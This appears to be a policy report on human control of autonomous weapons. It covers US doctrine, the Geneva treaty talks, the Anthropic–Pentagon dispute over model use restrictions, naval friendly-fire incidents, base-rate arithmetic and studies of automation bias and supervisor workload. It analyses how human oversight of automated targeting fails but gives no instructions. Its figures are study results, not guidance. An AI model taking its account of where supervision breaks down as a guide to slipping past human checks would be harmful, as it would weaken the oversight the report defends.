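US policy requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, including a judgment that the use will be lawful. It does not mean manual control. The US government says "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level may differ between weapons, places and even functions of one weapon. It opposes a ban, and argues that automatic identification and targeting can make strikes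 more accurate and reduce civilian casualties.

The uncrewed vessel could meet this standard in several ways. One admiral might allow automatic fire at missiles but require an operator's approval for boats. Another might allow automatic fire at both in waters believed to be empty. If the link failed, the directive would require the weapon either to stay within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, or to stop or seek an operator's input. That constrains the weapon without demanding the impossible from a supervisor with 4 seconds. But the word "appropriate" doesn't determine whether the gun may fire at a boat if the link fails. Officials have to decide that when they approve the weapon, and two governments using the same wording could reach opposite decisions. Just Security finds "meaningful human control" equally ambiguous, so replacing the American phrase with the one its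 critics prefer wouldn't solve the problem.

Hepworth and colleagues prefer *meaningful human command* to control, which they think assumes constant supervision that is slow and gives an enemy a radio link to attack. Their model is mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates work out how to carry it out. Responsibility rests on the orders, the training behind them and the testing that shows what the machine can do. An earlier paper by Devitt used the same term for instructions that a commander writes in advance, modelled on the documents patients write to say how doctors should treat them if they can't speak.

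For the vessel, the order might be: "Defend yourself against missiles. Warn boats, but do not fire at them without approval. If you lose contact, return to the group." This order is clear, still applies when communications are jammed, and shows what the commander decided. The difficulty arises when the limits conflict with the mission.

A fictional example from Hepworth and colleagues shows this. A commander sends an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital, and tells it to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves this afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues treat the decision as good initiative, which it probably is for an ambulance. If the vessel used the same reasoning to fire at a boat, later approval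 would not help the people aboard. Command can therefore work for weapons only if some limits are absolute, whatever the software calculates about the mission. With such limits, command is much closer to the ICRC's proposal than its name implies.

Wood wants the people responsible for autonomous systems to work like military dog handlers. A dog is opaque to its handler and sometimes disobeys, but a handler who has trained with it learns when it is likely to go wrong, and is responsible for the decision to release it. Handlers of autonomous systems would likewise take part in the software's training, try to trick it, go with it on operations and help investigate its failures. An officer could order a handler to use the system, but the handler would have to refuse if it seemed too dangerous to civilians.

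This account deals with understanding better than the other two. A handler who had watched the vessel's software confuse fishing boats with attack craft at dusk would know to keep the gun off near a fishing fleet. The approach also partly answers the argument about responsibility, because it gives the person who takes the blame both knowledge and the right to refuse.

The analogy also fails in other ways. A dog's mistake usually affects one patrol, but 30 vessels running the same software could all make the same mistake, as Wood acknowledges. A handler 40 km from a vessel can't sense that something is wrong as someone standing beside a dog might, and can't restrain the vessel if the link is down. An instinct for familiar situations is also not much help in new ones. And the handler could become a convenient person to blame for faults that began with a manufacturer or an admiral.

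A navy could combine the accounts by using handlers who know how the software fails and giving orders whose limits still apply when nobody can reach the software. People who want a treaty could accept much of that, but they would still insist that some of the limits be the same for every navy.

### What states agreed in Geneva

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and makes decisions by consensus. Its expert group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", wording that partly satisfies each side.

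In August 2026 Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a binding treaty with the two bans the ICRC wants, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed that the convention's members start negotiating one. About 100 states supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, arguing that existing law is sufficient, as the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* ("Who decides to fire?") reports.

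On 21 November, after a week of meetings, the members agreed to start drafting international rules. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". English-language reports give the compromise wording as "develop" or "elaborate". The experts have 2027 and 2028 to write a text, and they may recommend whether it should be binding.

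States have still not settled the hardest questions, which are whether to ban any category of weapon and how much human control the rest would need. In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. Under the consensus rule, a single government can still block the final text. According to Al Bayan, some observers would move the talks outside the convention if that keeps happening. A treaty negotiated there could be stricter, but the states with the most advanced weapons might not join it.

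The timetable also makes it hard to settle the rules first. The US Navy expects to receive its 30 medium uncrewed vessels by the end of 2028, just as the drafting is due to finish. If the Navy arms them by then, it will do so under its own policy.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the United States, the AI company Anthropic tried to limit the Pentagon's use of its model Claude through its contract. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and six months later insisted that it be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, in a court filing, Anthropic said it had agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. US policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, so "all lawful uses" could include them.

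In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which stopped military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic defended its restrictions on privacy and AI safety grounds, and called the designation retaliation for its public statements. The Pentagon feared that a supplier that builds its own restrictions into a model could block work the department had authorised. Both concerns are reasonable. A commander needs to know that software won't block a lawful order in the middle of an operation, and a developer may have good grounds to think its model unfit for choosing whom to kill.

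The courts have split over the two designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as unlawful retaliation. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority didn't doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

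Neither court decided how much control people must keep over a weapon. A contract is also a weak way to settle that, since it binds one company and the Pentagon can buy from another. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that under the ruling a law against hostile foreign actors could reach every contractor. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

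## Whether the record of ship defences carries over

Automatic ship defences have been in service for a long time, but how far their record supports autonomy elsewhere depends on how often they stopped real attacks and how often they left harmless aircraft alone. Navies publish a fair amount about attacks but almost nothing about harmless aircraft, because they don't announce it when a cruiser tracks an airliner and takes no action.

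### Combat since 2023

For most of the history of ship defences, there was little combat to learn from. According to Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles*, the US Navy fired more air defence missiles in 15 months of fighting around the Red Sea than in the previous 30 years. That fighting began in late 2023, when the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, started attacking ships.

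In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the Navy's surface forces, said it had fired 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6 missiles, 20 missiles of two other types and 160 shells from five-inch guns, according to TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired*. The destroyer *Carney* alone had 51 engagements in six months, according to Yeni Safak's *USS Carney had 51 engagements with Houthi targets in Red Sea*, which quotes Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary. By mid-2025 the Navy had fired 297 Standard missiles of three types at the Houthis, according to figures in the foreign-policy magazine Responsible Statecraft.

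Most of these numbers measure ammunition used rather than success, and ships often fire more than one missile at a target. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) reports "380 separate engagements", but that is also the total number of missiles and shells, so someone may have counted each round as an engagement.

The war with Iran in 2026 was much larger. Admiral Brad Cooper, by then head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), told Congress in May that American and partner forces had intercepted more than 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles. The US Army put its own share at over 1,200 missiles and drones. CENTCOM declined to give the Navy's share, according to TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury*, so the public record consists mostly of reports about individual ships. The destroyer *Spruance* downed 12 drones and four anti-ship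 cruise missiles (Naval Today, *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*, 2026). The *Frank E. Petersen Jr.* warded off "scores" of missiles and drones (Hlad, *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home*, 2026).

On 7 May, Iran attacked three destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz with missiles, drones and small boats. CENTCOM said that none of the attackers hit a ship (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Confirms Iranian Attack on U.S. Navy Destroyers in Strait of Hormuz*). It also denied Iran's September claim to have struck two destroyers (Naval Today, 2026, *US denies Iranian claims of strikes on two navy destroyers*). Both accounts come from the US military, but the Navy would struggle to hide a badly damaged destroyer for long. The ships' defences have evidently worked well against the attacks they were built for.

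Land defences did less well on at least one occasion. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command centre in Kuwait early in the war. MPR News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses* (2026) reports that an Army investigation found the drone had got past the defence systems.

The published counts also don't show how much the machines did alone, and the Navy has not said how often its ships used Auto-Special, the Aegis setting that fires without an order. The accounts by Cooper and the *Carney*'s commander, described earlier, suggest that people usually made the decision to fire. In January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. Automatic fire is most likely in such cases, but the Navy has not confirmed which mode the gun was in. The combat record is therefore good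 evidence that trained crews with automated radars, tracking and guidance can defeat missile attacks, but much weaker evidence about machines that select targets on their own.

### Five cases of the wrong target

The failures are better documented, because inquiries followed them.

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared. The crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. The captain authorised the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people aboard.

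Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing and giving a civilian reply to the coded query. But sailors reported a military reply and told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the system had worked as designed and that sailors under stress had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. It accepted that the captain had acted reasonably given what they told him.

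The equipment didn't help them, though. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so somebody had to read it several times off a small display to work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The sailor who checked the coded answers had probably left his equipment pointed at the airport as the airliner flew away from it, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

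The next case occurred on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, when Iraq fired anti-ship missiles at the battleship *Missouri*. The ship launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. A few kilometres away, the Phalanx gun on the frigate *Jarrett* locked on to the chaff and opened fire, and four of its rounds hit the *Missouri*, injuring nobody. A British destroyer shot down the one missile that was a threat. The Pentagon later attributed the burst to the gun's automatic target-acquisition mode, which the crew had left on with a friendly ship in a possible line of fire.

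In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* was practising with its Phalanx gun in the Pacific while an American A-6 attack aircraft towed the target. The gun tracked the aircraft instead and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. Phalanx selects targets by how they move, and the aircraft moved much like the target. The investigation blamed the officer who ordered the gun to fire before the A-6 had flown out of range.

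Patriot is a land-based system, but people on both sides of the debate cite it alongside ship defences because it works on similar principles. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, Patriot software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery received no valid identification signal from the aircraft. The battery's crew had limited communications with other units and about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen. On 2 April another Patriot unit fired at a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot whose instruments warned that a radar had locked on to him fired at the radar, which turned out to belong to a Patriot battery.

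The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss listed many causes, including Patriot's broad criteria for recognising such missiles, the firing rules, the training and the aircraft's faulty identification equipment. It also found that if the Patriot crew had waited a little, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, criticised a largely automatic operating procedure and training that taught crews to trust the software. The Army had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which waiting is dangerous, but Iraq launched only a few missiles.

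The most detailed recent case is that of the cruiser *Gettysburg*. Late on 21 December 2024 (GMT), it fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed the first jet just after its crew ejected. The other missed the second jet by about 30 metres, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The ship's crew targeted a third jet but did not fire.

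The sailors' screens labelled the jets "unknown". The Houthis had just launched drones and cruise missiles at the group, and the crew concluded the jets were more missiles. The ship's identification system had failed repeatedly during the voyage, but the sailors on watch did not know it was failing that night, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was faulty.

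The crew was also poorly prepared. The *Gettysburg* had sailed with the carrier on only seven of the previous 45 days, and its crew had no part in planning that night's air strikes. They thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the officer responsible gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

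Investigators concluded that the captain should not have fired, given all the information available to him, and the Navy relieved him. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary, lists three causes: too little joint training, too little cohesion in the group, and too few sailors on the cruiser who challenged the decision. It does not mention the identification system, but Navy officials told reporters that the identification problem affected ships across the fleet and that the service had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. A count of causes based only on official summaries would therefore attribute too many of them to people.

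Two incidents in the war with Iran don't yet belong with these cases. In March 2026 officials first suggested that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three American F-15Es, but Ryan describes later reports that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot was responsible (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*). An American F-16 went down over the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, and a day later investigators were still considering friendly fire, enemy fire and mechanical failure (IBTimes UK, *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16*, 2026).

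### Where the faults lay

A machine error here means that the software or equipment produced a wrong result. A human error means that people misread a correct result or gave a bad order. Team failures fall between the two and occur when a person or machine had the right information but it never reached the place where it was needed.

| Incident | Machine error | Human error | Failure between them |
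|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | None of importance | Sailors misreported altitude and identity | The main screens did not show altitude |
| *Jarrett*, 1991 | The gun took chaff for a missile | The crew left it in automatic near a friendly ship | The crew knew about the *Missouri*, but the gun fired regardless |
| *Yugiri*, 1996 | The gun followed the aircraft, not the towed target | An officer ordered fire too early | The gun could not tell which object the crew meant |
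| Patriot, 2003 | Software classified aircraft as missiles | Crews fired without checking elsewhere | Training discouraged doubt, and poor communications left little to check against |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | The identification system and data link failed | The captain fired, and nobody effectively objected | The watch did not know about the identification fault |

Other readers might put some of these entries in different columns. For example, the *Yugiri* inquiry found human error, but the officer's order was dangerous only because the gun could not distinguish an aircraft from its target. The entries in the last column are the hardest to dispute, because in every case a person or a machine had information that would have prevented the shot, or could have had it within a minute or so.

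In their paper *Algorithms of Armageddon* (2021), retired US Navy captains Galdorisi and Tangredi draw a different conclusion from the Navy's past tragedies. They argue that decision-makers often did not get the right information in time because war moved faster than the human brain, and that artificial intelligence can now help. That is plausible for the *Vincennes*. A program that compared the sailors' reports with the Aegis data could have warned the captain that the aircraft they described as descending was climbing.

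It is less persuasive for the later cases. The Patriot crews had a fast machine that gave them a clear but wrong answer. On the *Gettysburg*, better software would still have relied on faulty identification data unless it could detect the fault. More trust in the machines might have saved the passengers of Flight 655, but it would not have saved the three airmen killed in 2003. In *AI Safety*, a report for the Navy by the research organisation CNA, Lewis (2019) accordingly calls for "Goldilocks" trust, neither too much nor too little. The right amount depends on how often the machine is wrong in a given setting, which can change a great deal even if nobody modifies the machine.

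### The same machine in a busier sky

Suppose a program classifies tracks as hostile or harmless and is right 99% of the time for each kind. On a day of heavy attacks, 50 of the 100 tracks around a ship are hostile, while on a quiet day near a busy coast, 5 of 1,000 are.

| | Heavy attack | Quiet day |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 50 | 5 |
| Harmless tracks | 50 | 995 |
| Hostile tracks it labels hostile | 49.5 | 4.95 |
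| Harmless tracks it labels hostile | 0.5 | 9.95 |
| Share of its alarms that are right | 99% | 33% |

On the quiet day, two of every three alarms are false, even though the program is the same. Its 1% error rate now applies to 995 harmless tracks instead of 50, and there are far fewer real threats to find.

In general, if *h* is the share of tracks that are hostile, *s* the chance that the program recognises a hostile one, and *f* the chance that it calls a harmless one hostile, then:

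**Share of alarms that are right = sh / (sh + f(1 − h))**

To get back to 99% on the quiet day, engineers would have to cut *f* from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 20,000, or add a second check. If the second check were also 99% accurate and made its mistakes independently, and the ship acted only when both checks agreed, about 98% of alarms on the quiet day would be right, though the ship would miss a few more attackers. This works only if the checks really are independent. The *Gettysburg* seemed to have several independent checks: the identification system, the data link, the radar aircraft and the crew's knowledge of the flight plan. All of them were weak on the same night, and the crew's false belief that the jets had landed made the "unknown" labels seem to confirm an attack.

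By the Defense Science Board's account, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 2003, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. It also fired at two friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five of its targets was friendly. Even so, its chance of misjudging any single aircraft must have been tiny. The board reasoned that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which made a few shootdowns likely even at a very low error rate.

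The Red Sea figures look much better. If McLane's tally of 220 missiles includes the *Gettysburg*'s two, about 1 missile in 110 went towards an American jet. This does not show that ship defences would be 99% accurate elsewhere. Both mistakes happened within a minute or so on one ship, so the true rate is very uncertain. The rate also describes, like the 99% in the table, a sea where many of the unidentified objects flying towards a warship were weapons.

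The proportions of hostile and friendly objects can change within a single night. While the Houthi missiles were arriving, a fast unidentified object near the *Gettysburg* was quite likely to be hostile. Later, as the attack thinned out and the carrier's aircraft returned, a similar object was much more likely to be friendly. A rule that was sensible during the attack could have been reckless a few hours later, so somebody had to notice the change and revise the rule.

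### Which new uses stay close to the record

The record carries over best where the targets, the surrounding traffic and the available checks all stay much the same. Putting Phalanx on another crewed ship to stop missiles in the open ocean meets those conditions. Greg Avicola's proposal to let today's destroyers direct missiles carried by small uncrewed vessels mostly meets them too. The destroyer's crew would still see the tracks and decide when to fire, and only the launcher would be elsewhere. However, the crew would depend more on its data links, and the *Gettysburg*'s links were among the things that failed.

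The record carries over less well to an automatic gun on the uncrewed vessel itself, even if it fires only at missiles. The missile would look the same on the gun's radar, but nobody aboard would hear a helicopter pilot on the radio or see that a friendly ship had moved in behind the target. Even with a crew aboard, the *Jarrett* hit the *Missouri*. A group with ten such guns would have many more possible lines of fire to track.

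Many attack drones fly at about the speed of a light aircraft, so a rule based on speed distinguishes them from harmless traffic much less reliably than it distinguishes cruise missiles. But crews have shot down a great many drones since 2023, so there is recent experience to study. An unnamed US official quoted by IBTimes UK said that escorting merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz meant getting close to drones and missiles in flight, which made it "hard to tell what's what", and that near misses with friendly forces were common. If the official is right, counting only the drones destroyed would make the defences' record look better than it is.

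Air defence around cities and large bases differs even more from ship defence, because airliners, police helicopters and allied aircraft share the sky. Patriot's record in 2003 is discouraging, and it is a better guide to this setting than Phalanx's four decades of service.

The record of ship defences is least useful for judging weapons that search for their targets, such as drones that search a road for military trucks or a vessel that picks out hostile boats in a crowded strait. When a ship defends itself, the target's approach is a clue, because few harmless things fly straight at a ship just above the waves. A searching weapon lacks this clue, since a parked truck or an anchored boat doesn't reveal its owner's intent. It will also pass many harmless trucks or boats for each real target, as on the quiet day in the example. A navy could fairly cite its ship defences as proof that automatic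 tracking and guidance work, but it would need new evidence that the software picks the right target.

The voyages of the converted Ghost Fleet ships are a far better guide to software that only steers than the record of shooting down missiles, which is no evidence either way.

### What data would settle it

The Navy could answer much of this from data that its ships already produce. Aegis keeps detailed records, which showed Fogarty's investigators that Flight 655 had been climbing. For each engagement since 2023, analysts would need the mode, the software version, how the system and the crew each classified the target, and what it turned out to be. They would also need to know how many harmless tracks there were, how many the system or crew classified as hostile, even briefly, and why nobody fired. Those near misses matter most because there are too few shootdowns to measure a rate.

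*Aegis Modernization Program*, a review by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), found too little data to judge the effectiveness of most current versions of Aegis. The office has assessed the effectiveness of one Baseline 9 version, but the result is classified. It expects the Navy to finish testing the Baseline 9 series in fiscal 2027 and the newer Baseline 10 in 2028.

The office did say publicly that this version was "not currently operationally suitable", because of concerns about its reliability and availability. In February 2025 it approved a plan to test the same version's resistance to cyberattack aboard the *Frank E. Petersen Jr.*, the destroyer that later came through 40 days of combat. The ship's survival is compatible with the office's concerns, because a crew can restart a frozen display or work around a faulty radar many times without harm. The combat results will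 look excellent until a fault occurs at a bad moment.

A navy can collect evidence for a new setting before it allows the weapon to fire. It could run the software on live traffic with the launchers disconnected, as Aegis crews do when they try out their doctrine statements, and record every object the software would have attacked. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 20,000, testers would need about 60,000 varied harmless tracks without a mistake, by the same calculation as for the ladder of evidence. A ship that meets 500 a day would collect that many in four months. Testers should run some of the trials with the identification system or data link switched off. They can't learn from peaceful traffic how well the software recognises an attacker, so they would have to test that in exercises.

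If the software would have fired at ten of those 60,000 harmless tracks, its false-alarm rate would be about 1 in 6,000. Even at that rate, if 5 in every 1,000 tracks were hostile, about 3% of its attacks would be on something harmless.

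## Whether a supervisor can still step in

Ship defences have always had sailors nearby who could shut off the weapons. Plans for armed drones and uncrewed vessels usually keep a person in that role, but move them to another ship or ashore and often give them more machines to watch.

Take the vessel described earlier, which sails 40 km ahead of a carrier group with an automatic gun. Its software mistakes a fishing boat for an attack craft. To prevent the shot, a supervisor on the destroyer must:

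1. notice that the gun is about to fire
2. understand the situation well enough to see that the software is wrong
3. have time to decide and act
4. have a working link to the vessel.

If the failures are independent, a supervisor who meets each of the four requirements 90% of the time would meet all four only 66% of the time. An attack makes all four harder at once, because the supervisor is rushed, the screen is crowded and signals are often jammed.

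### Noticing

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) measured how long people supervising several armed drones take to deal with problems. Their 12 participants, mostly officers or trainee officers, each ran four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Three participants worked at each of four levels of computer help. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds, which put the human on the loop.

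Once participants had turned to a drone in trouble, they took 81.5 seconds on average to solve its problem. A second drone waited 35 seconds for them to finish with the first. But when participants did not notice that a drone needed them, the delay averaged 264 seconds. Some forgot to attack a target and left the drone circling, and others let a drone fly into a defended area.

A 30-second veto is of little use to someone who takes four minutes to notice a problem. The two times are only loosely comparable, though, because the four-minute average covers all four levels of help, while the veto existed only at the highest, where a coloured box appeared before each automatic shot. The simulation also ran several times faster than a real mission. With so few participants, the exact times mean little, but the gap between 264 seconds and 35 seconds is large enough to suggest that overlooking a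 problem causes longer delays than being busy with another one.

Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier research in which people lost track of events when their workload was heavy and when boredom made them complacent. Both conditions are likely on a long patrol. *Attune* (2026), a paper on the attention of robot operators, reports that people who monitor robots remotely either watch camera feeds for long periods or wait for the system to alert them. But alerts help only with faults that the software can recognise, and the software would report the fishing boat as an attack craft without any sign that something was wrong.

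People do catch such errors in some conditions. In a DARPA contest for robots that explore tunnels, each team could have only one human supervisor. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that had designed its robots to need almost no human involvement. At the first event, the supervisor saw that the robots were sometimes reporting the wrong objects or the wrong locations for them. The supervisor was a member of the team who knew what the robots ought to find, and so was closer to Wood's idea of a handler than to a sailor monitoring a screen of unfamiliar contacts.

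### Knowing when the machine is wrong

A supervisor who notices the alert still has to judge it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It can lead a person to act on bad advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to think it more reliable than one's own judgment. The Patriot crews of 2003 accepted a wrong classification, and the crew of the *Vincennes* disregarded correct data.

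*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military-themed experiment on these tendencies. The researchers surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, from either an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Each person did this ten times, and the researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

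People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the program, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. Other influences were small. Harder pictures raised the chance of a change by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the program as extensively tested raised it by about 1.7.

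Much of the advice was correct, so changing an answer does not by itself show automation bias. The participants were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds with no time limit, which is barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a program. The end of the curve is also uncertain, because few participants had a strong background in AI. Only 25 answered both of the survey's factual questions on AI correctly.

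A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), addresses some of these problems. In May 2025, the researchers gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Of the 529 they invited, 236 took part. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To look for bias, they used only the easier pictures, which participants could check against a guide, and separated good advice from bad.

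| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, share of trials in which the advice was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was correct, share of all easier trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

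The third row is the most useful because only wrong advice can mislead. Wrong advice misled the cadets less than half as often as it misled the public, even after the researchers adjusted for the cadets' better practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The figure probably overstates distrust. The number of trials is about what one would expect if they counted every easier picture with AI advice, including those where the participant's first answer was already right and didn't need changing. They acknowledge that participants may have refused to switch because they were confident in their first answer, and cadets who got 77% right in practice often had good reason to be confident.

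The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that their adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. The description made little difference to comparable members of the public. A navy would want its supervisors to respond as the cadets did, provided that the claims about testing are true.

Both experiments gave people advantages that a supervisor at sea may lack. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, had no other work, and knew that every picture required a decision. The vessel's supervisor would see "attack craft" on the screen before forming any opinion. The experiments also didn't test the second kind of error, in which people fail to act because the machine gives no alert. This kind is more important for a human on the loop, whose job is mostly to do nothing until something goes wrong.

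### Why better automation can hide its errors

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

As the software improves, a supervisor has less reason to trust their own doubts about it. Suppose a supervisor catches 80% of the software's errors but also doubts 5% of its correct classifications. If the software is wrong once in 20 times, 1,000 classifications contain 50 errors. The supervisor rightly doubts 40 of them and wrongly doubts about 48 correct classifications, so nearly half of the doubts are justified. If the software improves until it is wrong once in 1,000 times, the supervisor still has about 50 false doubts but less than one justified doubt on average, so only about 1 doubt in 63 is justified. After months of this,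 a sensible supervisor learns to ignore their doubts, including the rare justified one.

Better software can make the team safer even if the supervisor catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose that with the improved software, the supervisor's catch rate falls from 80% to 20%. Errors that get past both the software and the supervisor still drop from 1 in 100 classifications to 1 in 1,250. The risk is that planners will assume the supervisor still catches 80%, as in the old trials. They would then expect an error to get through in 1 of every 5,000 classifications, when the actual rate would be four times that. They might also let the software take on more dangerous work because they are relying on a human check that now misses most errors.

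### The school in Minab

A strike in the war with Iran may have involved a failure of this kind, but the cause is disputed. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The attack killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, when the article appeared.

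The site had once been part of a military compound. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises a Bloomberg report in which officials described the internal investigation. They said some staff had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to check targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data and there was no evidence its software was at fault.

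In March, Semafor's sources had blamed people instead. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that analysts missed public information about the school and changes in satellite images, including new walls and a separate entrance. Software that compared old and new images might have caught the mistake.

The two accounts are compatible. People could have put the wrong information into the database, and others could then have taken the lack of a warning from the software as a sign that someone had checked the information. If so, the strike was an error of omission, the kind of error that the aircraft experiments did not test. A human was also in the loop, since Maven helps staff choose targets and does not fire weapons.

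### How many vehicles one person can watch

The third requirement, time, becomes harder to meet as one person supervises more machines. Researchers estimate the limit with a simple formula:

**Vehicles per person = time a vehicle can go without attention ÷ time each check takes + 1**

If a vessel can go 60 seconds without attention and each check takes 15 seconds, one supervisor can oversee up to five vessels (60 ÷ 15 + 1). After checking the first vessel, the supervisor has time to check four others before the first needs attention again.

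In this example, each vessel takes up 20% of the supervisor's time, so five vessels is the maximum and would leave no free time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance got much worse once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying below that level would limit the supervisor to three vessels.

The formula also assumes that the supervisor turns to each vessel the moment it needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the time for each check:

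**Vehicles per person = time without attention ÷ (time for each check + waiting time) + 1**

If a vessel waits an average of 15 seconds for attention, the maximum number one person can supervise falls from five to three. With a 45-second wait, it falls to two. In one experiment, waiting times cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the kind of computer help. The 36% reduction occurred with the system that fired automatically unless someone vetoed it. Automatic firing reduced the work, but people still overlooked problems.

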